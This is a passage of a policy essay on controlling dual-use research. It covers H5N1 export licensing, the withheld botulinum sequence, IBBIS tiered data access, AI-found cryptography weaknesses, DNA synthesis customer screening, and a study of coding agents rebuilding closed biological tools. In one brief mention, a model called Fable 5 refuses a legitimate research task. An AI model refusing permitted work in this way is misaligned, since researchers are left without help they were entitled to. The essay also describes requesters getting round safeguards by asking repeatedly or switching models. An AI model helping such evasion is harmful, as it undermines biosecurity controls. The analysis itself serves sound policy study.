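The Dutch government also required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his manuscript to *Science*, an American journal. European Union rules require a licence to export certain goods and technology with both military and civilian uses, and the government decided that they covered the manuscript. Fouchier applied under protest, arguing that the rules exempted basic research, and received the licence in April 2012.

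Erasmus Medical Center challenged the licence requirement in court. A Dutch court sided with the government in 2013. An appeals court annulled that ruling in 2015 on procedural grounds, without deciding whether a scientist needs a licence to publish research like this.

Export licensing gives a government the power to block a paper, which the NSABB lacked. But officials could only allow or forbid the export, and once they had allowed publication, they could not control who read the paper. The same rules would presumably have applied if Fouchier had tried to send withheld details to a trusted colleague outside the European Union. Selective sharing would then have required him to get permission one country at a time, which is more work than publishing worldwide under a single licence.

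AI developers could have a similar problem if export controls apply to their models. The US order of June 2026 would have stopped Anthropic from giving a vetted foreign laboratory even a carefully limited version of its restricted models.

### The botulinum report of 2013

In 2013, scientists at the California Department of Public Health reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin, found in a sick infant. In their tests, none of the antitoxins against the seven known types neutralised it. At the team's request, the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published the discovery without the toxin's genetic sequence, which was to be withheld until a treatment existed.

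*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* suggests that withholding the toxin's sequence may also have increased the risk, even though it seemed cautious because people with bad intentions might have used the sequence to obtain the toxin. Defenders need sequences too, and a company that screens DNA orders, for example, has trouble recognising a dangerous one it has never seen.

The restriction also made it harder for other scientists to check the claim. When they eventually studied the toxin, they found that it was a hybrid of two known types. In 2015, a team that included CDC scientists published tests showing that the country's existing antitoxin against one of those types neutralised it.

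The California team acted reasonably on the evidence it had, and two years is not long for a scientific correction. But the team withheld the sequence because of the supposed danger, and doing so slowed the work that showed the danger was much smaller. It would have been better to send the sequence and samples to several independent laboratories at once, and to keep them from the public until those laboratories had reported. *H5N1*, a commentary on the bird flu dispute, argues that a restriction on scientific results needs some means of sharing them with trusted researchers and institutions.

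AI developers rely on similar private judgements when they restrict a subject because their own tests show that a model could help an attacker. If outsiders cannot see the tests or use the model, they cannot easily show that the developer has overestimated the danger. Anthropic had an outside reviewer assess its findings on Mythos 5.1. This roughly follows the lesson of the botulinum case, although one reviewer is less reassuring than several laboratories working independently.

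### Data held by a third party

In October 2025 *Science* published a paper under an arrangement much closer to what the NSABB had wanted in 2011. A team led by researchers at Microsoft had used AI to redesign harmful proteins on a computer, and found that the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders often missed the new versions. The team spent months helping to fix the software before publishing. The paper explains the problem and the repair but leaves out the sensitive data and code, which the team gave to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva.

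IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries to the sensitive data and the software that produced it. Applicants must give their name, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and approved researchers sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality. The arrangement allows IBBIS to release material later if the risk falls, and to pass it to another trusted organisation if IBBIS can't continue. Microsoft funded the arrangement with an endowment.

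Several things that went wrong with the H5N1 papers went better here. The authors arranged a funded custodian before publication. Its authority came from an agreement with them, so no government had to volunteer for the role. The paper was also easier to split into public and restricted parts. Readers can understand that the screening software had a flaw without seeing the designs that got past it, whereas influenza surveillance laboratories wanted the details that the NSABB proposed to remove.

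It is less clear how well the vetting works, because IBBIS does not appear to have published how many people have applied, how many it has refused or how long they waited. Approving everyone would add little security, and a six-month wait would make the repository of little use to a doctoral student. Annual figures on requests, decisions and waiting times would reveal either problem without exposing sensitive data.

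IBBIS also cannot take back what it has shared. At the National Academies workshop, Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warned that "once anybody gets access to it, it's out of your control". He added that access tiers are particularly hard to design for a tool such as a biological design system, because a person either has the tool or does not.

### Biosecurity data levels

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general version of this arrangement for data that could train biological AI models. The proposal would sort newly created data into five biosecurity data levels (BDLs) according to what a model might learn from it.

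| Level | What the data could teach a model | 
|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below, which is the vast majority of biology |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, in viruses from families that could cause pandemics among animals |
| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in viruses from families likely to infect people |
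| BDL-4 | What makes altered viruses worse than natural ones, in families likely to cause human pandemics |

BDL-0 data would stay completely open, and controls would become stricter at each higher level. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest physical security keys, download limits for each user, tamper-proof logs, and software that detects unusual behaviour, such as a large download shortly before someone leaves their job. They also suggest planting decoy data that no legitimate user should need, so that anyone who opens it attracts attention.

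They recommend a trusted research environment for the most sensitive data. Researchers send their programs to a secure computer that holds the data, and take away only results that someone has checked. Health researchers in England already study patient records this way through a system called OpenSAFELY. This removes much of the difficulty that Brase described, because the custodian can end a researcher's access and leave them with only the approved results. An AI model trained on highly hazardous data has to stay inside the environment as well.

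Bloomfield and colleagues put data on how viruses behave in higher tiers than genetic sequences because they expect models trained on it to gain more dangerous skills. That assumption may be wrong, since they acknowledge that several models already predict a virus's fitness from sequences alone. If that approach keeps improving, the lower tiers will need stronger protection, but much sequence data is already public.

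They would also lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, since sharing it quickly could save many lives. This is sensible, though an attacker could read the data too, and nobody could restrict it again.

Universities may be reluctant to take part. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a University of Virginia academic who sits on promotion committees points out that such committees reward scientists for publishing open code and models, and took years to do even that. Most would give no credit for a carefully restricted release. A laboratory would also have to pay to maintain a controlled service long after its grant had ended. Microsoft's endowment covers that cost for IBBIS.

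A commercial chatbot already has the basic structure of a trusted research environment. The model stays on the developer's computers, users send in questions, and the developer can inspect each answer before sending it. But a research environment is normally open only to vetted people with approved projects, while almost anyone can use a chatbot.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In late 2026 AI companies had to decide how much to publish about their own discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They are also strengthening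 their models' safeguards to prevent anyone from using the models to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

The companies did say that the weaknesses do not affect the government's new post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers. This tells defenders which systems to move to. Like nearly any warning that people can act on, it also reveals something to attackers. They get a rough idea of where to look, and knowing that an attack exists may encourage them to search.

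Anthropic had been much more open in July, when *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks in detail, one on a proposed signature scheme and one on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither affected any system in use. Publishing attacks on systems that nobody relies on yet, and withholding attacks on systems that people do rely on, is a clearer rule than any biologists have found.

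Withholding a result is also easier to justify when the weakness it exposes can be fixed. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, and critical systems sooner. As more organisations do the same, the withheld result becomes less dangerous, although an attacker who has stored old encrypted messages might still read them. Nobody can replace the human immune system in the same way, so a dangerous result about a virus may stay dangerous for decades.

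The partial announcements caused confusion. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week in which Anthropic published a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged everyone to upgrade immediately because of private disclosures from AI companies, and other official statements said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Even security experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was, and cryptocurrency prices plunged. The companies and the government issued coordinated statements on 5 December, partly to calm people. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported on 8 December that the NSA was disputing reports that it had asked companies to pause this kind of research.

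Outsiders had to trust the reassurances because they could not examine the weaknesses. The botulinum case suggests that independent experts should check such findings in private, and many cryptographers are qualified to do so. In their statement, the companies mention consulting the government but no outside academics.

### Goldwasser's argument

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser accepts that discoverers should hold back findings that threaten systems in use while others assess the danger and prepare repairs. But she objects to slowing the research itself (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). People trust a cipher because many experts have tried to break it and failed, so less research would give people less reason to trust the ciphers they use. She also argues that nobody can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few AI laboratories.

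Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as the article discloses, but her argument does not depend on that. If rivals will make the same discovery anyway, secrecy only delays them. That delay is much more useful to someone who is replacing a cipher than to someone who has no repair to make. Her argument is therefore weaker for research on enhanced viruses, where finding the danger first may not give defenders a way to remove it, and where the research itself can cause an accident.

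### Voluntary review in the 1980s

The US government had already tried to limit what cryptographers published. In 1977 an NSA employee, apparently acting on his own, warned an engineering society that presenting cryptography papers at a conference might break arms export law. The conference went ahead. The following year the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, to keep his encryption device secret, then withdrew the order after protests.

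A study group that included academics and the NSA's chief lawyer looked for a compromise. According to Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982), the group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. Under the voluntary system it recommended, authors sent papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency could suggest changes, deletions or delays, and had to explain them as far as it could. Authors who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, three of them chosen by the president's science adviser, and were free to ignore the result.

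By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers. It raised security concerns about two, and settled both to everyone's satisfaction. Davida, who sat on the study group, voted against the system because he feared it would become compulsory. The NSA, by contrast, worried that an author might publish a major breakthrough before the agency could react.

Wallerstein doubted that other fields could easily copy the arrangement. Cryptography then had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the reviewing agency was expert in the subject. The system lasted about a decade. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) quotes Bobby Ray Inman, who ran the NSA when the system began, as saying that it "fell apart" when the uses of cryptography multiplied.

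The NSA had also reviewed some research proposals before the work began, as Imperiale would like biologists to do. It approved a grant to Ron Rivest, who used the money to help develop the RSA encryption system. According to an internal NSA history, the proposal was too general for the agency to notice the threat. But the agency's mistake benefited the public, since RSA came to protect most encrypted internet traffic. Inman later said that if he were deciding again, he would care more about how quickly strong encryption could reach private users.

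This arrangement is more plausible for the leading AI companies' own discoveries than it was for academic cryptography by the 1990s, because there are so few of these companies. Two companies can consult one expert agency about a handful of findings. The arrangement would not work for their models' answers, because millions of users can ask about cryptography and no agency could read every reply before it was sent.

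### Partial answers from AI models

A redacted paper has the same gaps for everyone who reads it, but a model writes a new answer each time. Suppose that it leaves out a sensitive detail 90% of the time, independently on each attempt. Someone who asks 20 times would obtain it with probability

$$1-0.9^{20} \approx 88\%.$$

The developer would do better to decide in advance which details to withhold and to check each answer against what the same account has already received. Otherwise a determined user could assemble the full answer from several partial ones. Wybitul feared a similar tactic, in which attackers would split up their questions.

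The model should also tell the user that it has left something out. When a journal redacts a paper, readers can see that it is incomplete. If a model just becomes vague, a researcher can't tell whether it is withholding information or lacks it, and might follow an incomplete laboratory safety procedure, believing it is complete. The notice could name the general subject and explain how a qualified person can apply for the rest. It need not identify the exact detail, which could tell an attacker what to search for.

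That application route has to exist before the developer starts withholding answers. *Science* insisted on one in 2011, but the government failed to build it, which left only the choice of publishing everything or nothing. AI developers can use trusted access programmes for people who belong to an approved organisation, but an independent scientist or a small foreign clinic would still have no route, like the influenza laboratories that nobody had agreed to serve.

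A partial answer is most useful when the person needs only a general explanation. A student who asks why some viruses spread more easily than others can learn a great deal without any laboratory detail, and a journalist writing about the Microsoft study does not need the protein designs. But a vaccine researcher who asks which features of a virus antibodies recognise gets almost nothing from an answer that leaves those features out, so the developer still has to decide whether to trust the researcher with the full answer.

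## Customer checks by DNA suppliers

Private companies that make DNA to order have to decide many times a day whether to trust a customer. A scientist submits a genetic sequence through a website, and the company builds the molecule and ships it. Most orders are harmless, and many of the alarming ones are for vaccines or diagnostic tests. Customers want their DNA quickly and cheaply. These checks are the control in biology most like an AI service's decision whether to answer a request, because the supplier judges both the content of each order and the person placing it.

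### How a supplier handles an order

*Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) describes what a supplier should do when, for example, a university scientist orders a gene from a dangerous virus to develop a diagnostic test. It draws on forms written for the industry by IBBIS, the Geneva nonprofit that also holds Microsoft's restricted protein data.

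When the scientist opens an account, the supplier collects a name, email address, phone number, delivery address and institution. Staff check the name against government watchlists, see whether the email address matches the institution, and look up the delivery address on a map. Every new customer goes through this, even one who wants only harmless DNA.

Software then compares the order with databases of known sequences. If it finds a "sequence of concern", meaning one that could help someone build a dangerous biological agent, it flags the order. Some flags are unimportant, because dangerous microbes also carry routine genes for things like metabolism. Several tools therefore grade their flags, and one tool uses five levels.

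If the concern remains, the supplier asks about the scientist's identity, affiliation and purpose. It might confirm identity with a video call or an official document. It checks affiliation by looking for a profile on the institution's website, publications, grants or permits, and checks that these fit the sequence ordered. It also asks for a written description of the purpose and, where possible, a biosafety officer's signature. If the officer confirms that the institution has approved the work, the supplier does not have to assess the project itself.

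The supplier then ships the DNA or refuses the order. If the answers leave it worried about the customer, it can also make a report, which in the United States usually goes to the FBI.

Purpose is the hardest of the three to check. Suppliers told Carter and colleagues that customers often write only "research purposes". Longer answers are not much easier to judge, because an expert on one pathogen may know little about another. At an IBBIS workshop, a participant with a doctorate in biomedical engineering tried to assess orders involving several organisms and came away with more sympathy for professional screeners.

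Affiliation is easier to check, but the usual signs of it vary from country to country. IBBIS planned to require a biosafety officer's signature from every established institution, until it learned that some highly reputable laboratories have no formal approval process. It now accepts other evidence, such as proof that the institution is a legal entity and provides safety training.

### What the questions add

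When Anthropic's classifier flags a biology request, the user usually gets an answer from a weaker model, and nobody asks what the request was for. A DNA supplier investigates flagged orders, which gives honest customers a way to get them approved.

Asking is worthwhile if it costs less than refusing. Let $p$ be the chance that a flagged order is malicious, $H$ the harm it would do, $C$ the cost of refusing an honest customer, and $F$ the cost of the follow-up. Let $r$ be the share of malicious customers who get through the questions. If every honest customer passes, asking beats refusing when

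$$F + p\,r\,H < (1-p)\,C.$$

Suppose one flagged order in 10,000 is malicious and would do £10 million of damage if shipped. The expected harm from shipping without questions is then £1,000 per flagged order. Suppose also that a refusal costs an honest laboratory £2,000 and that follow-up questions cost £50. Asking is then better than refusing even if the questions stop nobody, and better than shipping without questions if they stop more than about one malicious customer in 20.

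If the damage would be £1 billion, asking follow-up questions is better than refusing only if fewer than about 2% of malicious customers get through. A written description and a friendly video call are unlikely to keep the rate that low. These figures are invented, but they suggest that follow-up questions are best suited to moderately dangerous orders. For the most dangerous sequences, a supplier needs evidence that is much harder to fake, such as a government permit to hold the pathogen.

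A supplier's questions, unlike a chatbot's, lead to people and documents outside the conversation. They also take time, which advance approval would save. In one pilot scheme, the screening service SecureDNA issues exemption certificates that link a biosafety officer's approval to the screening software. An AI developer could similarly let an officer approve one researcher for one subject. Flagged requests on that subject would go through, but the safeguards would still stop the researcher's other flagged requests. This would be narrower than current trusted access programmes.

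### American rules since 2010

Suppliers began screening orders before any government asked them to. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, trace the practice to the early 2000s and say companies did it partly to make sure any regulation would be sensible.

In October 2010, HHS issued voluntary guidance for companies that sell double-stranded DNA. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a legal review, calls it the world's first national screening guidance. The guidance advised suppliers to verify their customers and to compare orders with the genes of select agents and of pathogens under export control. HHS rejected a suggestion to let refused customers appeal, because companies already reserved the right to decline orders for many reasons.

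The revised guidance of October 2023 was also voluntary but much broader. It covered RNA and single-stranded DNA, and it addressed resellers, research institutions and the makers of benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. It also recommended that suppliers look for harmful genes from organisms not on any official list. Customers were supposed to declare sequences of concern and offer evidence of a legitimate use in advance.

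In April 2024, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* under an executive order on AI. Scientists with federal life-science funding would have to buy only from suppliers that followed the framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. But suppliers needed only to declare that they complied, and the government had no formal method of checking. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* explains that the requirements were to take effect in two stages, in April 2025 and October 2026.

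The executive order that suspended funding for gain-of-function research was issued on 5 May 2025, nine days after the first stage was due to begin. It also required officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they took 18 months. In the meantime, some researchers told Epstein and colleagues that they thought the framework had replaced the 2023 guidance, which nobody had explicitly withdrawn.

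The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its main requirements. Anyone with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must verify its customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards and test both the screening software and the suppliers. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

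王 (2026) reported in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that the biologist Drew Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but that he doubted NIST would get enough money to do so much work in so little time. Without enough money, certification could end up resembling the self-declarations it was meant to replace.

### Who has to screen in late 2026

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
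|---|---|---|---|
| Main text | National policy of November 2026 | Guidance of October 2024 | Proposed Biotech Act of December 2025 |
| Status | Phasing in, with full force in October 2027 | Published and voluntary | Under consideration, with adoption expected in 2027 |
| Who must comply | Recipients of federal life-science funding, through the suppliers they choose | Nobody | Businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA and RNA in the EU |
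| Main penalty | Loss of federal funding | None | Up to 5% of a company's global annual revenue |

The European proposal is the strictest of the three, but it is not yet law. The British guidance includes some measures that the 2024 American framework did not, such as asking customers who order sequences of concern for government-issued identification. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) note in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that the British guidance has no enforcement mechanism like the American funding condition.

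An American supplier can be liable if it sends a regulated sequence to someone who is not authorised to have it. It therefore has a legal reason to check customers, even where screening is voluntary and no rule specifies how to do it.

The American policy puts the duty on the buyer, so a company that sells only to private customers can ignore it. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about a quarter of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding. A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would instead require every company that sells synthetic DNA in the United States to screen. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI supported legislation of this kind in an open letter in June, alongside leaders of American DNA manufacturers, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis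 Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The AI companies have an obvious interest in such legislation, because a mistaken answer from a chatbot is less likely to lead to a catastrophe if suppliers reliably stop dangerous orders.

### Participation, cost and the 2024 test

The main voluntary group is the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, or IGSC, which five companies founded in 2009. It now includes large Chinese suppliers such as BGI. According to Mehta and Hopkins, the major suppliers commonly screened orders by 2024, while smaller ones did so inconsistently. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) set a target that more than 80% of suppliers will screen both orders and customers by 2030, which suggests they think the present share is lower.

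The industry has no standard flag rate. Suppliers use different software and disagree about which sequences deserve a flag, so one company's rate would be a poor guide to another's. Epstein and colleagues report that Kane and Parker (2024) interviewed 18 companies for *Screening State of Play* and found that the sensitivity of their screening varied.

*Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Pálya, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2026) cites a cost of £0.95 per gene-length order for checking that customers are legitimate. If that is an average over all such orders, and one in 50 needs follow-up, each inquiry costs about £48, which might well be more than a supplier earns from a small order. The same research found that AI models with access to publication records and sanctions lists could match human experts at roughly a tenth of the cost, so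 checks may become cheaper.

A 2024 test found that 36 of 38 suppliers filled orders they should have questioned. The IGSC called the study misleading, saying that the suppliers had known the orders were connected with prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and that its members had screened both the sequences and the customer correctly.

The consortium's reply is partly convincing. The test used the name of a famous university, so it does not show that a stranger could have bought the same DNA. But only 12 of the companies belonged to the consortium, so its defence of its members does not explain what most of the others did. And if the university's name was what persuaded the companies, a dishonest employee there could have used it too. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters, had a similarly reputable affiliation, since he worked at a US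 Army biodefence laboratory.

### Why careful suppliers lose customers

Each supplier that screens pays for its own screening, while everyone benefits. Beal and Alexanian (2025), in *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*, explain that such a company may struggle to compete on price with one that does not screen, and may also lose customers who want their order quickly and with few questions. For the same reasons, a malicious customer would prefer the company that does not screen, as would many honest customers, who gain nothing personally from the delay and extra questions.

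The problem has grown as DNA has become cheaper. Software can screen a sequence at little cost, but an expert's time costs the same whether the order is worth £50 or £5,000.

In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed to screen orders automatically against a preselected, regularly updated list of worrying sequences, without the human review that other firms were planning. Their method was faster and cheaper but less thorough, and critics pointed out that many companies already did better. The two firms withdrew the idea within months. In November they helped found the IGSC, whose protocol required an expert to review possible matches with pathogens or toxins.

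Reputation was enough to settle that dispute, probably because the industry was small and the two companies had announced their plans. It works less well when nobody can tell whether a supplier that claims to screen actually does. NIST's tests could help by giving careful companies a certificate that careless ones cannot get. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers make about 30–40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, so foreign suppliers would have a reason to seek the certificate too. Mehta and Hopkins also warn that strict rules might protect large companies from smaller competitors, which can less easily absorb the cost of compliance.

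AI developers face similar commercial pressure, but they have no NIST certificate for their classifiers. Customers can easily notice when a model refuses too much, but noticing that a competitor's model refuses too little is much harder, and most customers have no reason to check.

### A shared record of refused orders

When one supplier refuses an order, the customer may simply go to another. The second supplier has no history with the customer and might accept an explanation that the first had good reason to reject. The IGSC's common protocol was partly an attempt to stop customers from shopping around in this way, but following the same rules does not give one company access to what another has learned about a customer.

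In 2004, the Harvard biologist George Church proposed a central clearinghouse as a remedy, but nobody built it. It would have investigated orders that matched select agents, looked for related orders at other companies, and alerted the supplier and the police if something seemed wrong. Some commenters on the 2010 guidance wanted a list of approved customers instead, but HHS thought this impractical because suppliers would have to share their customer lists and update them constantly. When HHS asked again in 2020, respondents suggested that the government keep lists of both pre-approved and restricted customers.

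Companies have reasons to resist sharing order information, since an order can reveal what a pharmaceutical firm is working on and a supplier's customer list is valuable to its competitors. Sharing between countries is harder, especially between the United States and China. SecureDNA's software partly addresses the confidentiality problem by comparing orders with its database while both are encrypted. A similar method might let suppliers find related orders without reading them.

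A refusal is also weak evidence of bad intent. Suppliers may turn down honest people who share a name with someone on a sanctions list, use a personal email address or cannot find a biosafety officer to sign the form. If every company automatically rejected anyone on the shared record, one clerk's mistake would bar a customer from the whole industry. It would be safer to treat an entry as a reason to ask why the earlier supplier had refused, and to delete the entry if the answer was satisfactory.

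Even a good record of refusals would miss some cases. Kevin Esvelt, one of the researchers who ran the 2024 test, worries that someone could divide a dangerous order among several suppliers. If no part looks alarming, no company refuses and there is nothing to record. Detecting the divided order would also require a shared record of accepted orders, which is closer to Church's clearinghouse and much more intrusive.

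The 2026 policy partly achieves this. Under it, screening services will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report concerns they could not resolve. Officials could therefore notice one customer trying several companies, but the next supplier might not hear about it unless officials told it in time.

Feldman and colleagues propose a shared exclusion list for biological AI tools, partly for a commercial reason. A company may hesitate to cut off a doubtful customer if it expects a competitor to take the business, and a shared list gives it less reason to hesitate. They note that banks already exchange information about suspicious customers through authorised channels. AI developers would need to decide what to share, since a log of someone's questions can reveal far more about them than a refused order for DNA.

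### Deliveries and answers

A DNA supplier needs a delivery address, which it can check against a map, compare with the customer's institution and give to the police. The address helps only if someone looks at it. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* used the name of an invented company to have a short piece of smallpox DNA, chosen to be as harmless as possible, delivered to a house in London.

An AI answer goes to whoever has logged in. The developer may know the user's payment card and approximate location, but the scientists in Anthropic's five biology cases hid their location or went through resellers. Resellers are a problem for DNA suppliers too, because the manufacturer ships to the reseller and may never learn who uses the DNA, although someone still has to receive the parcel and pass it on. Carter and colleagues consider the handling of resellers the least developed part of customer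 screening, since it depends on resellers admitting that they are resellers.

Because DNA has to be delivered, the supplier also has time to check the customer, which a chatbot lacks. It can hold an order for several days while it calls a biosafety officer, and a laboratory that planned ahead may hardly notice. The supplier's request is also easier to examine, because a sequence is a fixed string of letters, while a person can ask a chatbot the same question in any number of ways. Even so, AI-redesigned proteins have shown that screening software can miss a dangerous sequence.

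Benchtop synthesisers remove much of this advantage, because customers print the DNA themselves. The 2026 policy therefore requires new machines to block any job that a verified screening service has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. This is close to how a hosted AI model works, with a check on every request and no parcel to stop. But the manufacturer can at least investigate the buyer before delivering the machine. According to 王, Gigi Gronvall pointed out that people could still misuse the many machines already in laboratories. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange these machines.

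## When a refused requester can go elsewhere

A refusal does little to stop someone who can get equally good help elsewhere. In Anthropic's chikungunya case, the operator of the reselling platform began sending sensitive requests to other companies' models. A gate should therefore be judged by how much harder it makes the task for someone who will use the best available substitute.

Let $a$ be an attacker's chance of success with the restricted model, $b$ the chance with the best substitute, and $g$ the share of attackers who give up when refused. The gate lowers the average chance of success by

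$$a-(1-g)\,b.$$

If, as a made-up example, $a$ is 10% and $b$ is 8%, the gate lowers the chance by two percentage points when nobody gives up and by four when a quarter of attackers do. Comparing the restricted model with no help at all would overstate the reduction as ten points. Calling the gate useless because a substitute exists would ignore both the people who give up and the difference in quality.

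### Did American rules push research elsewhere?

A biologist who can't get American federal money for an experiment might do it abroad, find a private funder or switch to an organism that the rules don't cover. There is little evidence that this happens in pathogen research, though critics of research restrictions often say it does.

The best measurement comes from a different field, stem cell research. In 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for work on human embryonic stem cells. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, found that researchers at elite American institutions, and Americans who worked with foreign partners, drove the research after 2003. They concluded that scientists respond strategically to funding restrictions, and that even modest policy changes can alter who does the research and with whom.

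That is good evidence that restrictions change behaviour, but working with a foreign partner is not the same as moving a project abroad. Also, the stem-cell limits were a response to moral objections to using embryos. Scientists had no reason to hide their work, and collaborations that got round the limits did not make anyone less safe.

For pathogens, people most often cite the bat coronavirus research in Wuhan. The magazine Reason (2025) gives it as an example of critics' complaint that American rules failed to restrict the most dangerous experiments. But the 2014 pause did not cause the experiments to move to Wuhan. NIH continued to fund them during the pause, and an internal committee had let them go ahead, according to *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, an article by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know.

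Horsepox is a similar case. *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales* objects that the company Tonix sponsored the work without any oversight of possible misuse. But if NTI was right that a federally funded American laboratory would probably have escaped review too, Tonix had no American review to avoid. In that case, the example shows a gap in the rules but doesn't show that anyone moved to exploit it.

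Influenza researchers adopted safer methods to get funding under P3CO. This is the clearest example of a switch to less regulated work, and the rules were meant to cause it. Switching is a problem only when the new work is as dangerous as the old.

The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that refused work rarely moves elsewhere, because nobody is responsible for looking for such cases. GAO has repeatedly recommended that a single federal body assess the combined risks of high-containment laboratories, including the risks of privately funded work on pathogens that could cause pandemics. As of December 2025, no such body existed.

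NIH's 2025 suspension may provide a better test. Besides pausing projects at home, NIH ended its funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern" and in countries with inadequate oversight. This closes the gap that critics of the Wuhan grant complained about. But a foreign laboratory that finds other money can continue the research, and it no longer has to send NIH progress reports.

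### Rebuilding closed biological tools

A developer of a specialised biological AI tool may keep the tool's code private and serve only vetted users, but this protects little if someone else can build an equivalent from the published description. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the nonprofit SecureBio published a study of whether AI agents can build such equivalents.

In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents (AI models that write and run software by themselves) to rebuild selected functions of three tools. Each agent had 12 hours, one graphics processor, suitable training data and no internet access. In half the attempts, the agent also had the full scientific paper about the tool, and in the other half it had only the abstract. The researchers compared each rebuilt tool with the original on one measure of performance, where 100%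 meant equal performance.

They tested two closed models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-2.4T, which anyone can download and run. Each made three attempts at each tool under each condition, for a total of 72.

| Tool | Average scores of the four agents, with the full paper | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| A closed tool that proposes drug-like molecules | 99–101% | $13 |
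| A widely used open tool that designs protein sequences | 77–110% | $19 |
| A more complex open tool that generates protein structures | No clear success | $31 |

The agents' success with the first tool is less impressive than it looks, because the score measured only whether the proposed molecules were chemically valid, and a valid molecule may be far from useful as a drug. With the second tool, scores above 100% probably mean that the agents concentrated on the one measure the researchers had chosen rather than building something better overall.

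GPT-5.6 Sol returned copies of known structures, which made it appear to match the third tool. Opus 5 reached 60% in its best attempt, though its designs were far less varied than natural proteins. Kimi K3 scored zero every time. The time limit may explain some of this, because the original developers' training code also scored zero after 12 hours on the same hardware.

Some of the successes may also depend on memory. The two open tools were public before the models were trained, and an automated check found clear or suggestive signs of recalled details in 24 attempts, 17 of them on the second tool. An agent might do worse with a tool it had never seen.

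Leaving details out of the paper gave little protection. Having the full paper made almost no difference for the first tool and raised the average score for the second only from 84.5% to 92.2%. Developers who publish an abstract but withhold the methods may therefore inconvenience other scientists more than they hinder a capable agent.

Withholding data might work better, since the researchers gave the agents suitable data to train on. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, of the research organisation GovAI, estimate in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that training AlphaFold 2, a protein-structure model, cost about $1 million, while producing its data cost about $12 billion. But those data are public, and controls can protect only data that nobody has released yet. A tool can also sometimes be reproduced without its original data. The closed tool's original selection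 of molecules was not available, so the agents used a substitute collection and matched the tool's score.

Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that withholding a tool's code is not enough by itself to control its capabilities. That seems right for simple tools. For complex ones, keeping the code closed probably still delays access to those capabilities, although the agents are likely to improve.

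The study also contains a small example of substitution. The researchers wanted to include Claude Fable 5, but it refused, so they used models that would attempt the task. One of these, Anthropic's Opus 5, performed best on the second tool. Nobody can tell how much Fable 5's refusal hindered the researchers without knowing how well it would have done.

### A refused question about patient samples

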